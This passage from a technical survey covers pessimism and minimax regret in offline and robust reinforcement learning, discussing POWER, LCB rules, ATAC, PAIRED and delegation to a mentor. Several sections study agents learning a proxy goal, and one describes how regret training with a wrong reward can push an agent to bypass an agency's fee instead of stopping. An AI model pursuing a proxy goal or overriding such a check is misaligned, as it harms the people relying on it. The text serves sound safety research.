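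Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, deal with this by subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy. They suggest using the answers people preferred in the data as the baseline. Their method, POWER, looks for the language model with the highest reward relative to this baseline, while an adversary picks an unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. They present it as robust reward maximisation, but it is closer to minimising the largest baseline regret.

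In all four settings tested, on models with 8 billion parameters, POWER outperformed direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The measure was the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length. In one setting, POWER's win rate was 29.6% and DPO's was 18.5%. But POWER also changes how training treats long answers and encourages variety, so its worst-case reasoning may not explain the gain. A variant of DPO that other researchers derived from a similar worst-case objective did worse than plain DPO in three of the four settings.

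## What does pessimism guarantee when an agent learns from fixed data?

POWER learns from a fixed set of comparisons and cannot collect more. Offline reinforcement learning is the general form of this problem. The agent must choose a policy from a record of someone else's situations, actions and rewards, without trying anything itself. Health records and logs of human driving are typical sources of such data, because experiments on patients or in traffic would be dangerous.

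### Why untested actions look too good

An agent that takes the obvious approach of choosing the action with the highest average reward in its record can fail almost every time. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions, each of which pays a reward of 0 or 1. The first action has a true average of 0.99 and was tried 10,000 times. Each of the other 999 has a true average of 0.01 and was tried once. About ten of these will have paid 1 by luck, giving them an estimated average of 1, so the agent picks one of them and earns an average of 0.01 instead of 0.99.

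Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call the cause a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. Each estimate may be right on average, but the agent selects an action because its estimate is high, and the highest estimates tend to have the largest errors. Errors are largest for rarely tried actions.

Longer tasks make this worse because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and a record usually covers only a few of those policies. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and little data about most of both kinds, so some bad policy will probably look excellent.

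### The highest lower bound

A pessimistic agent gives each action an interval that very probably contains its true average reward, and picks the action whose interval has the highest lower end. This lower end is the lower confidence bound (LCB). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use the interval

recorded average ± √(2 ln(k/δ)) / √n,

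where k is the number of actions, n is the number of trials of this action, and δ is the accepted chance that some interval misses the truth.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and δ is 0.1. The square root of 2 ln 20 is about 2.45, so for an action with 1,000 trials the interval extends 0.08 to each side, and for one with four trials it extends 1.22. The second interval covers every possible reward.

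| Action | Trials | Recorded average | Interval | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.68 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 | 0.48 |

The pessimistic agent picks A, because 0.32 is higher than 0. This is the maximin value rule applied to a hypothesis set that contains every pair of true averages within the two intervals. An action's lowest value across this set is the lower end of its interval. Mixing the actions would not help, because both averages can be at their lower ends at once.

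Minimax regret over the same set picks B. The largest regret from taking A is 0.68, because the agent could get 0.32 when B would have given 1. The largest regret from taking B is 0.48, because the agent could get 0 when A would have given 0.48. With two actions, minimax regret always picks the one whose interval has the higher midpoint, which is 0.5 for B and 0.4 for A. It would therefore also pick an untried action over A. If the agent can randomise, it takes B with probability 0.59, which lowers the largest regret to 0.28. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows a similar case in which two actions have the same largest regret, maximin selects one of them, and randomising between them halves the regret.

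Minimax regret doesn't always favour untested actions. In the fee-guarded database example, acting is worth between −100 and 10, so its midpoint is −45 and minimax regret chooses the null action. Minimax regret avoids an untested action when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, whereas maximin avoids it whenever some tested action is certain to do better than the untested action's worst possible result.

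Both rules also choose the first action in the problem with 1,000 actions. That action's lower bound is about 0.95, so its largest regret is about 0.05, while any other action could have a regret of 1. The example is a good argument for taking uncertainty into account, but it doesn't favour maximin over minimax regret.

### From single actions to whole policies

When a task has many steps, the method of Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last one. For each action in each state, it estimates

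immediate reward + expected value of the next state − penalty,

where the penalty is larger when the record contains less about that action in that state. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting penalties in this way is equivalent to building a set of worlds consistent with the data and letting an adversary choose among them.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) states the maximin rule explicitly. The method scores each policy by the lowest starting value it gets from any value function that fits the data reasonably well, then chooses the policy with the highest score. The paper warns that too much pessimism can hide good policies. A separate penalty in every state treats all the estimates as too high at once, much as a rectangular set combines unfavourable probabilities that could not occur together. Applying pessimism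 only to the starting value reduces this problem.

### What the agent gets in return

The main guarantee has a short proof. Let R(a) be the true average reward of action a and L(a) its lower bound. Write a* for the best action and â for the one the pessimistic agent picks. If all the intervals contain the truth, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The first step holds because R(â) is at least L(â), and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than â. The agent's regret is therefore at most the width of the best action's interval, however little data the record contains about the bad actions. In the example, this width is 0.16 if A is the best action. If B is best, the width is 1, so the guarantee is trivial, and the agent's regret from taking A could be as high as 0.68.

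Jin and colleagues proved that, over many steps, the regret of their method is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the optimal policy would meet. Buckman and colleagues compared this kind of guarantee with the guarantee for an agent that acts on its estimates without any penalty. That agent's guarantee is good only if the data determine the value of every policy accurately, while the pessimistic agent needs just one good policy that the data cover well. They also let the designer set the strength of the pessimism, α, between 0 and 1. The guarantee weights uncertainty about the least-known policy by 1 − α and uncertainty about the good policy by 1 + α, so raising α reduces the first and increases the second. The best setting is usually between the two extremes.

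In tests on four small video games, a pessimistic agent copied the data-collecting policy when that policy was nearly optimal, and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied. The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation, while the agent without pessimism came close to optimal for some datasets.

A standard way to measure how well a dataset covers a policy is to divide how often the policy would reach each state and action by how often that pair appears in the data, then take the largest ratio. A quantilizer keeps the same kind of ratio below 1/q. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains why requiring a small ratio for every policy is unrealistic. If a task consists of 20 choices between two options and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are about a million sequences, and in any dataset at least one of them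 has a ratio of a million or more. Pessimism requires a small ratio only for the policy the agent aims to match. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that when the data cover everything, plain estimates reach the best possible worst-case rate without pessimism.

None of these guarantees covers errors in the recorded rewards. If the logs show a thousand free queries with high rewards because nobody recorded the agency's objections, the lower bound for bypassing the fee will be high. Rare disasters may also be missing from the data. An action with a 0.1% chance of disaster has a 37% chance of causing none in 1,000 trials. The interval accounts for this only if the designer includes the disaster in the range of possible rewards. If rewards could range from −100 to 10, for example, the interval for A would be 110 times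 as wide.

### Optimists and pessimists have the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues showed that worst-case regret gives no reason to prefer pessimism when learning from data, even though these theorems limit its regret. They studied rules that add α/√n (a different α from the one above) to each action's recorded average and pick the action with the highest total. A suitable negative α gives the LCB rule, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that picks the highest upper bound.

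Each rule can be judged by its largest average regret over all possible rewards, with the number of trials of each action held fixed. If m is the number of trials of the least-tried action, no method can guarantee an average regret much below the order of 1/√m. Every rule in the family, from the full LCB rule to its optimistic counterpart, matches this limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

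An agent can't tell from the fixed data whether a rarely tried action is good or bad. A pessimistic agent passes up the action even if it is good, while an optimistic agent takes it even if it is bad. When the rewards could be anything between 0 and 1, these two mistakes can be about equally large.

This result averages each rule's performance over all the records it might see, whereas the calculation for A and B started from one particular record, so rules with similar worst cases can still disagree about A and B. The result also allows large differences in practice. With only four trials of B, the theorem's upper limit on regret is above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

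In the theorem, pessimists and optimists have similar worst-case regret because the hypothesis set includes worlds where the well-tried action is poor. When a cautious agent has a harmless default that rules those worlds out, minimax regret itself gives a reason for pessimism. In the database example, a pessimist that never acts has a regret of at most 10, while an optimist that acts could have a regret of 100.

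### A criterion that pessimism wins

Rules with the same worst case can perform very differently on particular problems. The LCB rule does well if the record contains many trials of at least one good action. The optimistic rule does well if the record contains many trials of all the bad actions and few trials of the good ones, which is a much stricter condition. If there are ten actions and the record covers a random five of them thoroughly, Xiao and colleagues' formula gives the LCB rule the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. In their simulations, the share of problems on which the LCB rule did best approached 100% as the number of actions grew. With two actions, each rule was better half the time.

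Any rule that does very well on one problem does far worse than necessary on another, so Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted criterion. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by the expected error in estimating the best action's value when told which action is best, then compare rules by their largest weighted regret. The LCB rule is optimal by this standard up to a logarithmic factor, while the optimistic rule and the plain average can be worse by any factor.

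This is because the criterion divides each shortfall by the estimation error for the best action. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so it is about 16 times as large for B as for A. A shortfall therefore counts about 16 times as much when A is the best action as when B is. The criterion puts little weight on missing a good action that the record hardly covers, which is the mistake that pessimists make. Jin and colleagues call their method minimax optimal, and their proof also divides regret by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path.

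Someone who already wants to be judged this way has a good reason to be pessimistic, but the criterion gives no such reason to anyone who would mind missing B. The regret theorems describe what a maximin rule achieves when the data cover a good policy, but they don't show that someone who cares about regret should use it. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) similarly conclude in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* that pessimism may have no special role in offline learning, but they find it effective for guarantees that improve when the data cover the comparison policy well.

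A better defence is that the people who produced the record probably knew what they were doing, so the good actions are in it. That is plausible for experienced doctors but much less so for software that tries things at random. It also affects how much the experiments prove, because promising results almost always come from data produced by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, as Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They consider this unrealistic and think it biases research towards pessimistic methods. They also prove that the number of recorded episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even with the best data-collecting policy fixed in advance. They don't expect pessimism to help much in that worst case.

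### Never doing worse than before

A hospital or a company may care less about the best possible policy than about not making things worse. This calls for baseline regret, with the policy in current use as the reference. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy π that maximises

the minimum over θ in Θ of V(π, θ) − V(π₀, θ),

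where π₀ is the current policy and Θ contains all the worlds consistent with the data. Since keeping π₀ scores exactly zero, the chosen policy scores at least zero. It is therefore at least as good as π₀ in the true world, provided that Θ contains it.

The usual, stricter test accepted a new policy only if its worst case was at least as good as the current policy's best case. Suppose the current policy earns between 10 and 50 depending on demand, and a new one would earn 2 more at every level of demand. The usual test rejects the new policy because its worst case, 12, is less than the current policy's best case, 50. It would even reject the current policy as a replacement for itself. Baseline regret compares the two policies at the same level of demand, so it accepts the improvement.

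The agent can also make the comparison state by state, so it can use a new action where the data are good and keep the old one elsewhere. It may need to randomise to guarantee a gain. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and one change gains 1 in the first and nothing in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain by itself, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average gain of 1/2.

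The exact problem is NP-hard. It becomes tractable if the designers know exactly what the current policy leads to, because the rule then reduces to maximin value. Petrik and colleagues' practical method uses this case by treating the current policy's estimated effects as exact, and they report that the method significantly outperformed standard approaches.

### Relative pessimism

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought the same idea to neural networks with a method called ATAC. They call it relative pessimism, in contrast to the absolute pessimism of the LCB rule. An "actor" proposes a policy π, and a "critic" looks for a value function f that makes π look bad compared with the data-collecting policy μ without contradicting the data too much. Two quantities define the game:

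- S(π, f) is the average, over the recorded situations, of f's value for π's action minus its value for the recorded action.
- E(π, f) measures how badly f contradicts the recorded rewards and transitions, and is never negative.

The critic picks the f that minimises S + βE. The actor then picks the policy with the highest S. A small β lets the critic choose almost any f, which makes the agent very pessimistic, while a large β keeps f consistent with the data.

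The resulting policy is never worse than μ, for any value of β. Let G(π) be the true gain of π over μ, multiplied by a positive constant that depends only on the discount factor. The proof has four steps.

1. For π's true value function Q, a standard identity gives S(π, Q) = G(π). Since Q fits the world perfectly, E(π, Q) = 0, so S + βE equals G(π).
2. The critic picks the f that minimises S + βE, so its total is at most G(π). Because βE is never negative, S(π, f) is also at most G(π). The actor's score therefore never overstates the true gain.
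3. The data-collecting policy has a score of exactly 0 whatever f is, because it is compared with itself.
4. The actor picks the policy with the highest score, which is at least 0, so the true gain is at least 0 too.

The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true value function of every policy, that the actor can represent μ, that data are unlimited, and that both players find their exact optima. A second theorem covers limited data, where the policy may do slightly worse than μ. This shortfall shrinks as the data grow, provided that β grows more slowly than the number of data points. The guarantee concerns only average value, so a policy can satisfy it while occasionally doing something much worse than μ would.

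The two kinds of pessimism differ on actions A and B. The data-collecting policy took B four times in 1,004. An absolute pessimist always takes A. A relative pessimist with the same intervals keeps the old mixture exactly, because B might be better or worse than A, so a change in either direction could lose value. If the true averages match the recorded ones, the old mixture earns 0.401 and always taking A earns 0.400. An absolute pessimist can therefore do worse than the policy that produced its data, though only slightly in this case.

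In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared ATAC with a version that used absolute pessimism. They tested both on 24 datasets from D4RL, a collection of simulated robot tasks. ATAC's final policy scored higher on 17 datasets, lower on five and the same on two. The table shows the results for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
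| Running robot, mixed medium and expert data | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopping robot, medium data | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

On the hopping tasks, ATAC improved on the data-collecting policy for almost every β, while absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of values. But on all eight datasets based on human demonstrations, ATAC did worse than the policy that produced the data, which is a serious limitation for agents that learn from people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent what the humans did, which would break an assumption of the proof. They also chose β for each dataset by running policies in the simulator, which an offline agent could not do.

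### The question in 2025 and 2026

Pessimism is still the standard approach. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a design principle and calls optimism counterproductive for an agent that can't collect new data. This advice is good when the data cover a good policy, but Xiao and colleagues' theorem shows that it does not hold in the worst case. An agent that can keep experimenting has some reason to be optimistic, and *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) looks for a compromise.

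Recent theoretical work studies agents that are also penalized for moving away from a reference policy, as language models usually are in RLHF. For choices among a fixed set of actions, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes pessimism as "again provably beneficial". With n data points, the upper limit on regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n and again depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

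Results for tasks with many steps are less settled. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (November 2026) showed that a pessimistic method learns at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is large enough relative to the length of the task. It is not yet known whether the agent needs pessimism when this penalty is large. It might not, because the penalty already keeps the agent close to a policy that the data cover well, and so away from untested actions.

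## Does preparing for the worst environment make an agent safe or idle?

An agent can prepare for a set of possible environments instead of learning from a fixed record. If its designers can write down a model of each environment, the agent can plan, and otherwise it can train in simulations.

A robust Markov decision process is a planning problem in which the agent has several possible models of how its actions change the world. Under the maximin rule, the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected value across those models. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that this policy can be found efficiently if the transition probabilities can vary independently for each state and action. The planner can then work backwards from the end of the task, finding only the worst probabilities for each step.

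This shortcut adds pessimism, as the rectangular set did in the urn example. Suppose an underwater glider can travel up a coast and back, or stay in port. The current runs either north or south all day, and each leg takes 2 hours with the current and 6 hours against it, so the trip takes 8 hours either way. If the data are worth 9 and each hour of travel subtracts 1, the trip is worth 1 and the glider should go. But if the agent allows the current to change between legs, the worst case is 12 hours against the current. The trip is then worth −3, and an agent using maximin stays in port because of a combination of currents that cannot occur.

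Minimax regret is less sensitive to this mistake. Even with separate currents, the largest regret from going is 3, when both legs are against the current, and the largest regret from staying is 5, when both legs are with it. An agent that must pick one option therefore goes.

Designers can also rule out impossible combinations directly. One model, called "lightning does not strike twice", lets the probabilities differ from their expected values only a limited number of times. Another uses a finite list of complete worlds, so the current in one place determines the current elsewhere. Such a list can represent linked uncertainties, but the planner can no longer treat each step separately, which makes the computation much harder.

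Like maxmin expected utility, robust planning guards against a wrong model but not against bad luck. Rigter considers this natural for a policy that runs many times, because good and bad luck even out. Robust planning offers less protection to a glider that makes only one trip.

### Planning for the largest regret

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to the same kind of problem. They begin with a single known world, where a policy's regret is a sum of losses from its individual steps. Let V*(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s. Taking action a in that state loses

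V*(s) − (reward for a + average V* of the next state),

and the regret of a policy is the average total of these losses until the task ends. An older approximation compared each action only with the cheapest action available at that moment. It ignores later consequences, and policies based on it often had a high maximum regret.

The problem becomes harder when an adversary chooses the world. V* depends on the transition probabilities in all later states, so a change that hurts the agent may hurt the best alternative as much. The 2020 paper lets the adversary choose a new world at every step and presents the result as exact when the uncertainties in different states are independent. Rigter's thesis withdraws that claim because the method calculates V* for the next state as if the current world would continue, even though the adversary may switch to another. The correction cites a proof by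 Petrik and colleagues that just finding the largest regret of a given policy is NP-hard, even with independent uncertainties. By contrast, independence makes planning for maximin value efficient.

The method is therefore an approximation. It improves if the agent chooses a plan for n steps at a time and the adversary has to keep the same world for those steps. A larger n rules out more of the impossible combinations, but the computation quickly becomes too large.

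Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three problems with linked uncertainties, which the error doesn't affect. The first was choosing daily treatments for a patient whose response was unknown. In the second, a rescue robot crossed a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles were. In the third, a glider crossed part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm, and the possible worlds were 12 hourly forecasts of real currents.

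The method generally had a significantly lower maximum regret than robust planning and most alternatives. An exact search over policies that always take the same action in a given state also did well, but it could not solve the medical problem within ten minutes. With a larger n, the method did better than the search because its plans could depend on how many steps had passed. The method also did well on 100 new worlds in the medical and rescue problems, but the methods performed more similarly in the glider problem.

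These results show that a planner can reduce regret without solving the exact problem. The tests measured only maximum regret, which a maximin planner does not try to minimise, so they don't show that the agent is safer.

### A fixed limit on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning, a common approach to safe reinforcement learning, uses neither rule. The designer defines a cost separately from the reward, such as the number of trespasses, and sets a limit d. The agent then maximises

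expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

In the fee-guarded database example, suppose the agent gives world B a probability of 5%, its reward for acting is 10, and the limit is an average of one trespass per 100 tasks. Always acting would lead to an average of five trespasses per 100 tasks, so the agent acts with probability 1/5. If B had a probability of 1% or less, the agent would always act. Its behaviour therefore depends on the probability of B, which maximin value and minimax regret ignore. A jackpot in G would not make it act more often, because the limit does not depend on the reward.

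The main weakness is that an agent with the wrong probability for B can exceed the limit without any sign of it. A designer can require the limit to hold in every world, which applies worst-case reasoning only to trespasses. The agent would then act with probability at most 1%, because every query in B is a trespass.

Rigter also tested a constraint on bad luck in an environment the agent knows exactly. A gambler starts with 5 units and may bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. Each bet has a 70% chance of winning the stake, a 5% chance of winning ten times the stake and a 25% chance of losing it. Rigter's method first maximises the average over the worst 20% of runs, then maximises the overall average among the policies that achieve this.

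| Method | Average final amount | Average in the worst 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the overall average | 41.7 | 2.6 |
| Protect the worst 20%, then minimise the worst possible loss | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Protect the worst 20%, then maximise the overall average | 24.4 | 8.1 |

The second method stops betting after a jackpot, even though a few more bets could no longer affect the worst 20% of runs. Worst-case methods could therefore be somewhat less idle without giving less protection. But when the methods had to protect the worst 2% of runs instead, the best policy was never to bet.

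### Mazes that nobody can solve

These planning methods need a model small enough to compute with. More complex agents usually train in simulation, where an adversary can choose their environments.

An adversary that minimises the agent's value can do so by making the task impossible. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, it could put the goal where no path led to it. Every policy then earned nothing, so the agent had no way to learn which actions were better. Something similar happened to a simulated hopping robot when the adversary could apply forces to its joints. Once the researchers let the adversary use its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

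Dennis and colleagues' alternative, PAIRED, trains three programs together. An adversary builds mazes, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to use. The adversary's score is the antagonist's best reward over several attempts minus the protagonist's average reward. This difference estimates the protagonist's regret. An unsolvable maze scores 0 because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more, the highest score comes from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

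Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist follows minimax regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist could not do better even by changing their policies together. They acknowledge that training with several agents may never reach such an equilibrium. If it does, and the conditions of their theorem on successes and failures hold, the protagonist will solve every solvable maze. If failing earns 0, the condition on gaps requires the slowest success to earn more than half as much as the fastest. The theorem also assumes that a single policy can solve every solvable maze, a demanding assumption when the agent sees only the squares around it.

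In the 2020 tests, PAIRED's agents did much better than the others on difficult, hand-designed mazes. They solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and the one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a value-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. These were early results, and later methods estimate regret without a second agent.

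### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines whether this kind of training also helps an agent learn the right goal. In its main example, a mouse receives a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is usually somewhere else after deployment, the first mouse will still navigate the maze skilfully, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese. The reward is correct, but the agent has learned a proxy goal that fits most of the training mazes.

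Only mazes with the cheese away from the corner can reveal whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner. The study's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, these revealing mazes make up a share α of the mix, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly, because that policy loses at most 1 in each revealing maze and therefore at most α on average. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, for example, training can produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. If 90% of the mazes after deployment are revealing ones, its average loss could be as high as 0.9.

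The second theorem shows that minimax regret rules this out. The mouse sees the layout of each maze, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them and have a maximum regret of 0. Any policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, so its average loss is at most ε on any mix of these mazes it meets later. The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary doesn't always find the mazes with the highest regret.

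The first theorem shows only that ordinary training can fail in this way, so the researchers tested how often it does in three small gridworlds, varying the share of revealing levels.

| Gridworld | Most training levels | Revealing levels | Share of revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
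| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third gridworld, the mouse needs keys to open chests. A mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

The study compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly changes stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner gridworld, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were revealing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret calculations did well in all three gridworlds even when one level in 100,000 was revealing, the lowest nonzero share tested.

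Extra training does not explain the advantage of regret-based methods. In the dish gridworld, ordinary training for 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million, although regret-based training takes about twice as long to compute for the same number of steps. But the size of the advantage depends on the experiment's design. The researchers gave the mouse six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's, which favours the proxy goal. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly reliable.

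### When the regret estimates are wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result in each level. The researchers could compute this for their small gridworlds, but a designer usually has to estimate it. In practice, the researchers estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average result in a level from the best result it has ever achieved there.

This estimate worked badly with keys and chests. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. Its true regret is two chests, but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary is not rewarded for choosing that level. Revealing levels contain few chests, so an agent is unlikely to score highly in them by luck, and the estimates were therefore too low in the levels that mattered. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training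 here. ACCEL creates more levels like the ones it has stored, which probably made the problem worse by multiplying levels that had been stored because of wrong estimates.

In an appendix to the study, the researchers tried maximin training by having the adversary seek low value instead of high regret. This performed badly in both gridworlds they tested, including on ordinary levels. In most runs in the corner gridworld, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner.

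Deleting the unsolvable mazes would not fully solve the problem. If the best possible reward in the hardest remaining maze is 0.3, a policy that earns 0.3 everywhere already satisfies maximin value. The agent has no reason to earn more in an easy maze, and it may even pursue the wrong goal there. The study's theorem on maximin supports this. An agent that fails in this way is incompetent, and although it may look idle in some environments, it is not reliably cautious.

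### Regret that no agent can avoid

Regret-based training can also stall while the agent still has more to learn, as Beukman and co-authors argued in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Suppose some mazes end in a fork, with the goal hidden at one end and no clue as to which. If the agent gets one guess and a correct guess earns 1, the best it can do is toss a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5 in each version of the maze. Now suppose its regret in some ordinary mazes is 0.3, and it could learn to solve them perfectly. The adversary keeps choosing the forked mazes because their regret is higher, so the agent never practises in the ordinary ones.

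Better training would not remove this problem, because minimax regret ranks the two policies equally. The maximum regret is 0.5 whether or not the agent solves the ordinary mazes. In the database example, an agent that can neither tell G from B nor ask cannot get its maximum regret below about 9.1. Minimax regret would then allow the same agent a 9% chance of causing a loss of 100 in another world, even if the danger there is obvious and a harmless action would be best.

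Beukman and co-authors address this problem by applying the rule in stages. Once the agent cannot reduce its regret in the worst levels any further, their method fixes its behaviour in every situation that could have arisen there. The adversary then looks for the largest regret in the remaining levels, and the process repeats. In their experiments, ordinary regret-based training stalled, while this method continued to improve the agent. A designer who wants to use minimax regret for safety has good reason to adopt this refinement, because an agent that cannot do better in some levels should still act carefully in the others.

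The main theorem in the goal misgeneralization study avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can see which level it is in. For agents with a partial view, the study gives a weaker guarantee that allows for the unavoidable regret.

### Is this caution?

If the reward is correct and the agent can recognise each world, the study's theorems imply some protection against disaster. In the database example, values range from −100 to 10, so a tolerance of 0.02 on the study's scale of 0 to 1 is 2.2 points. If B makes up 1% of the training worlds, an agent that always acts loses only 1 point on average, which is within the tolerance, so ordinary training could produce an agent that trespasses every time it meets B. With regret-based training and the same tolerance, the agent would act in B at most 2.2% of the time. That is a large improvement, but still too often if a single trespass would be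 catastrophic.

But this agent is safe mainly because it has learned in training to tell the worlds apart and what to do in each. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explicitly assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in the revealing levels. In practice, the reward may be wrong in exactly those levels, since designers rarely anticipate unusual situations.

Minimax regret training can make an agent less cautious if the reward is wrong. Suppose the reward depends on the data the agent delivers but not on the agency's objections. Going around the fee then earns 10 in both simulated worlds, so an agent that stops in B has a regret of 10. A regret-maximising adversary would keep choosing B until the agent no longer stopped there. Ordinary training might not have removed this caution if B were rare.

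The researchers hope that more capable AI systems will make better adversaries that find rare, revealing environments sooner. That is plausible, but the quality of the reward in those environments matters more when the adversary is better. The adversary also needs a way to generate those environments. When no training level was revealing, ACCEL kept the agent from learning the wrong goal only if ACCEL's random changes could create revealing levels. For designers without a simulator that can create such levels, the researchers point to methods that let a deployed agent notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

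## Can a cautious agent still explore and ask for help?

An agent that keeps learning after deployment usually learns what works by trying actions. Researchers often judge such an agent by its cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all rounds. If this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent has learned the task. The agent must explore to achieve this, because an action it has never tried might be the best one.

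Some mistakes can't be undone, however. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to act optimally in the end in any environment must "try everything" infinitely often. For every conceivable event, including its own destruction, such an agent eventually either causes the event or loses the ability to cause it. A maximin agent has the opposite problem, because if it has a tolerable option, it never tries anything that might be terrible.

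### A trap that no learner can rule out

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions and two possible worlds. In the first world, action a earns 1 per round, while action b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In the second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in before its first action.

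Let p be the probability that the agent starts with a. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected regret is about 1,000 × (1 − p) in the first world and 1,000 × p in the second. The larger of these is at least 500 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More computing power doesn't help, because the first action either ruins the agent or teaches it nothing it still needs to know.

Under both maximin value and minimax regret, the agent tosses a fair coin here, because the best achievable value is the same in both worlds. If it also has a harmless action that earns 0.6 per round, it takes that action forever under either rule. The agent is safe, but its regret over 1,000 rounds is 400, and it never learns which of the other actions was good. If it can ask someone who knows, a single question reduces its regret to almost nothing.

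Many regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that someone resets the agent after each attempt, or by counting regret only from the agent's current position. By the second measure, an agent in the trap has no further regret, because nothing it does there makes a difference. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter if the class of environments is broad enough.

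### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that uses maximin value but can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent starts with a probability for each of many world models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At each step it does the following:

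1. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the models it kept.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

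In the fee-guarded database example, suppose the agent gives world G a probability of 93% and world B 7%. With β = 0.9, it considers only G and acts. With β = 0.95, it considers both worlds and does not act until evidence raises the probability of G above 95%. The third and fourth steps compare the agent's worst case with a plausible case for the mentor, which makes up for a maximin agent's refusal to pay for information.

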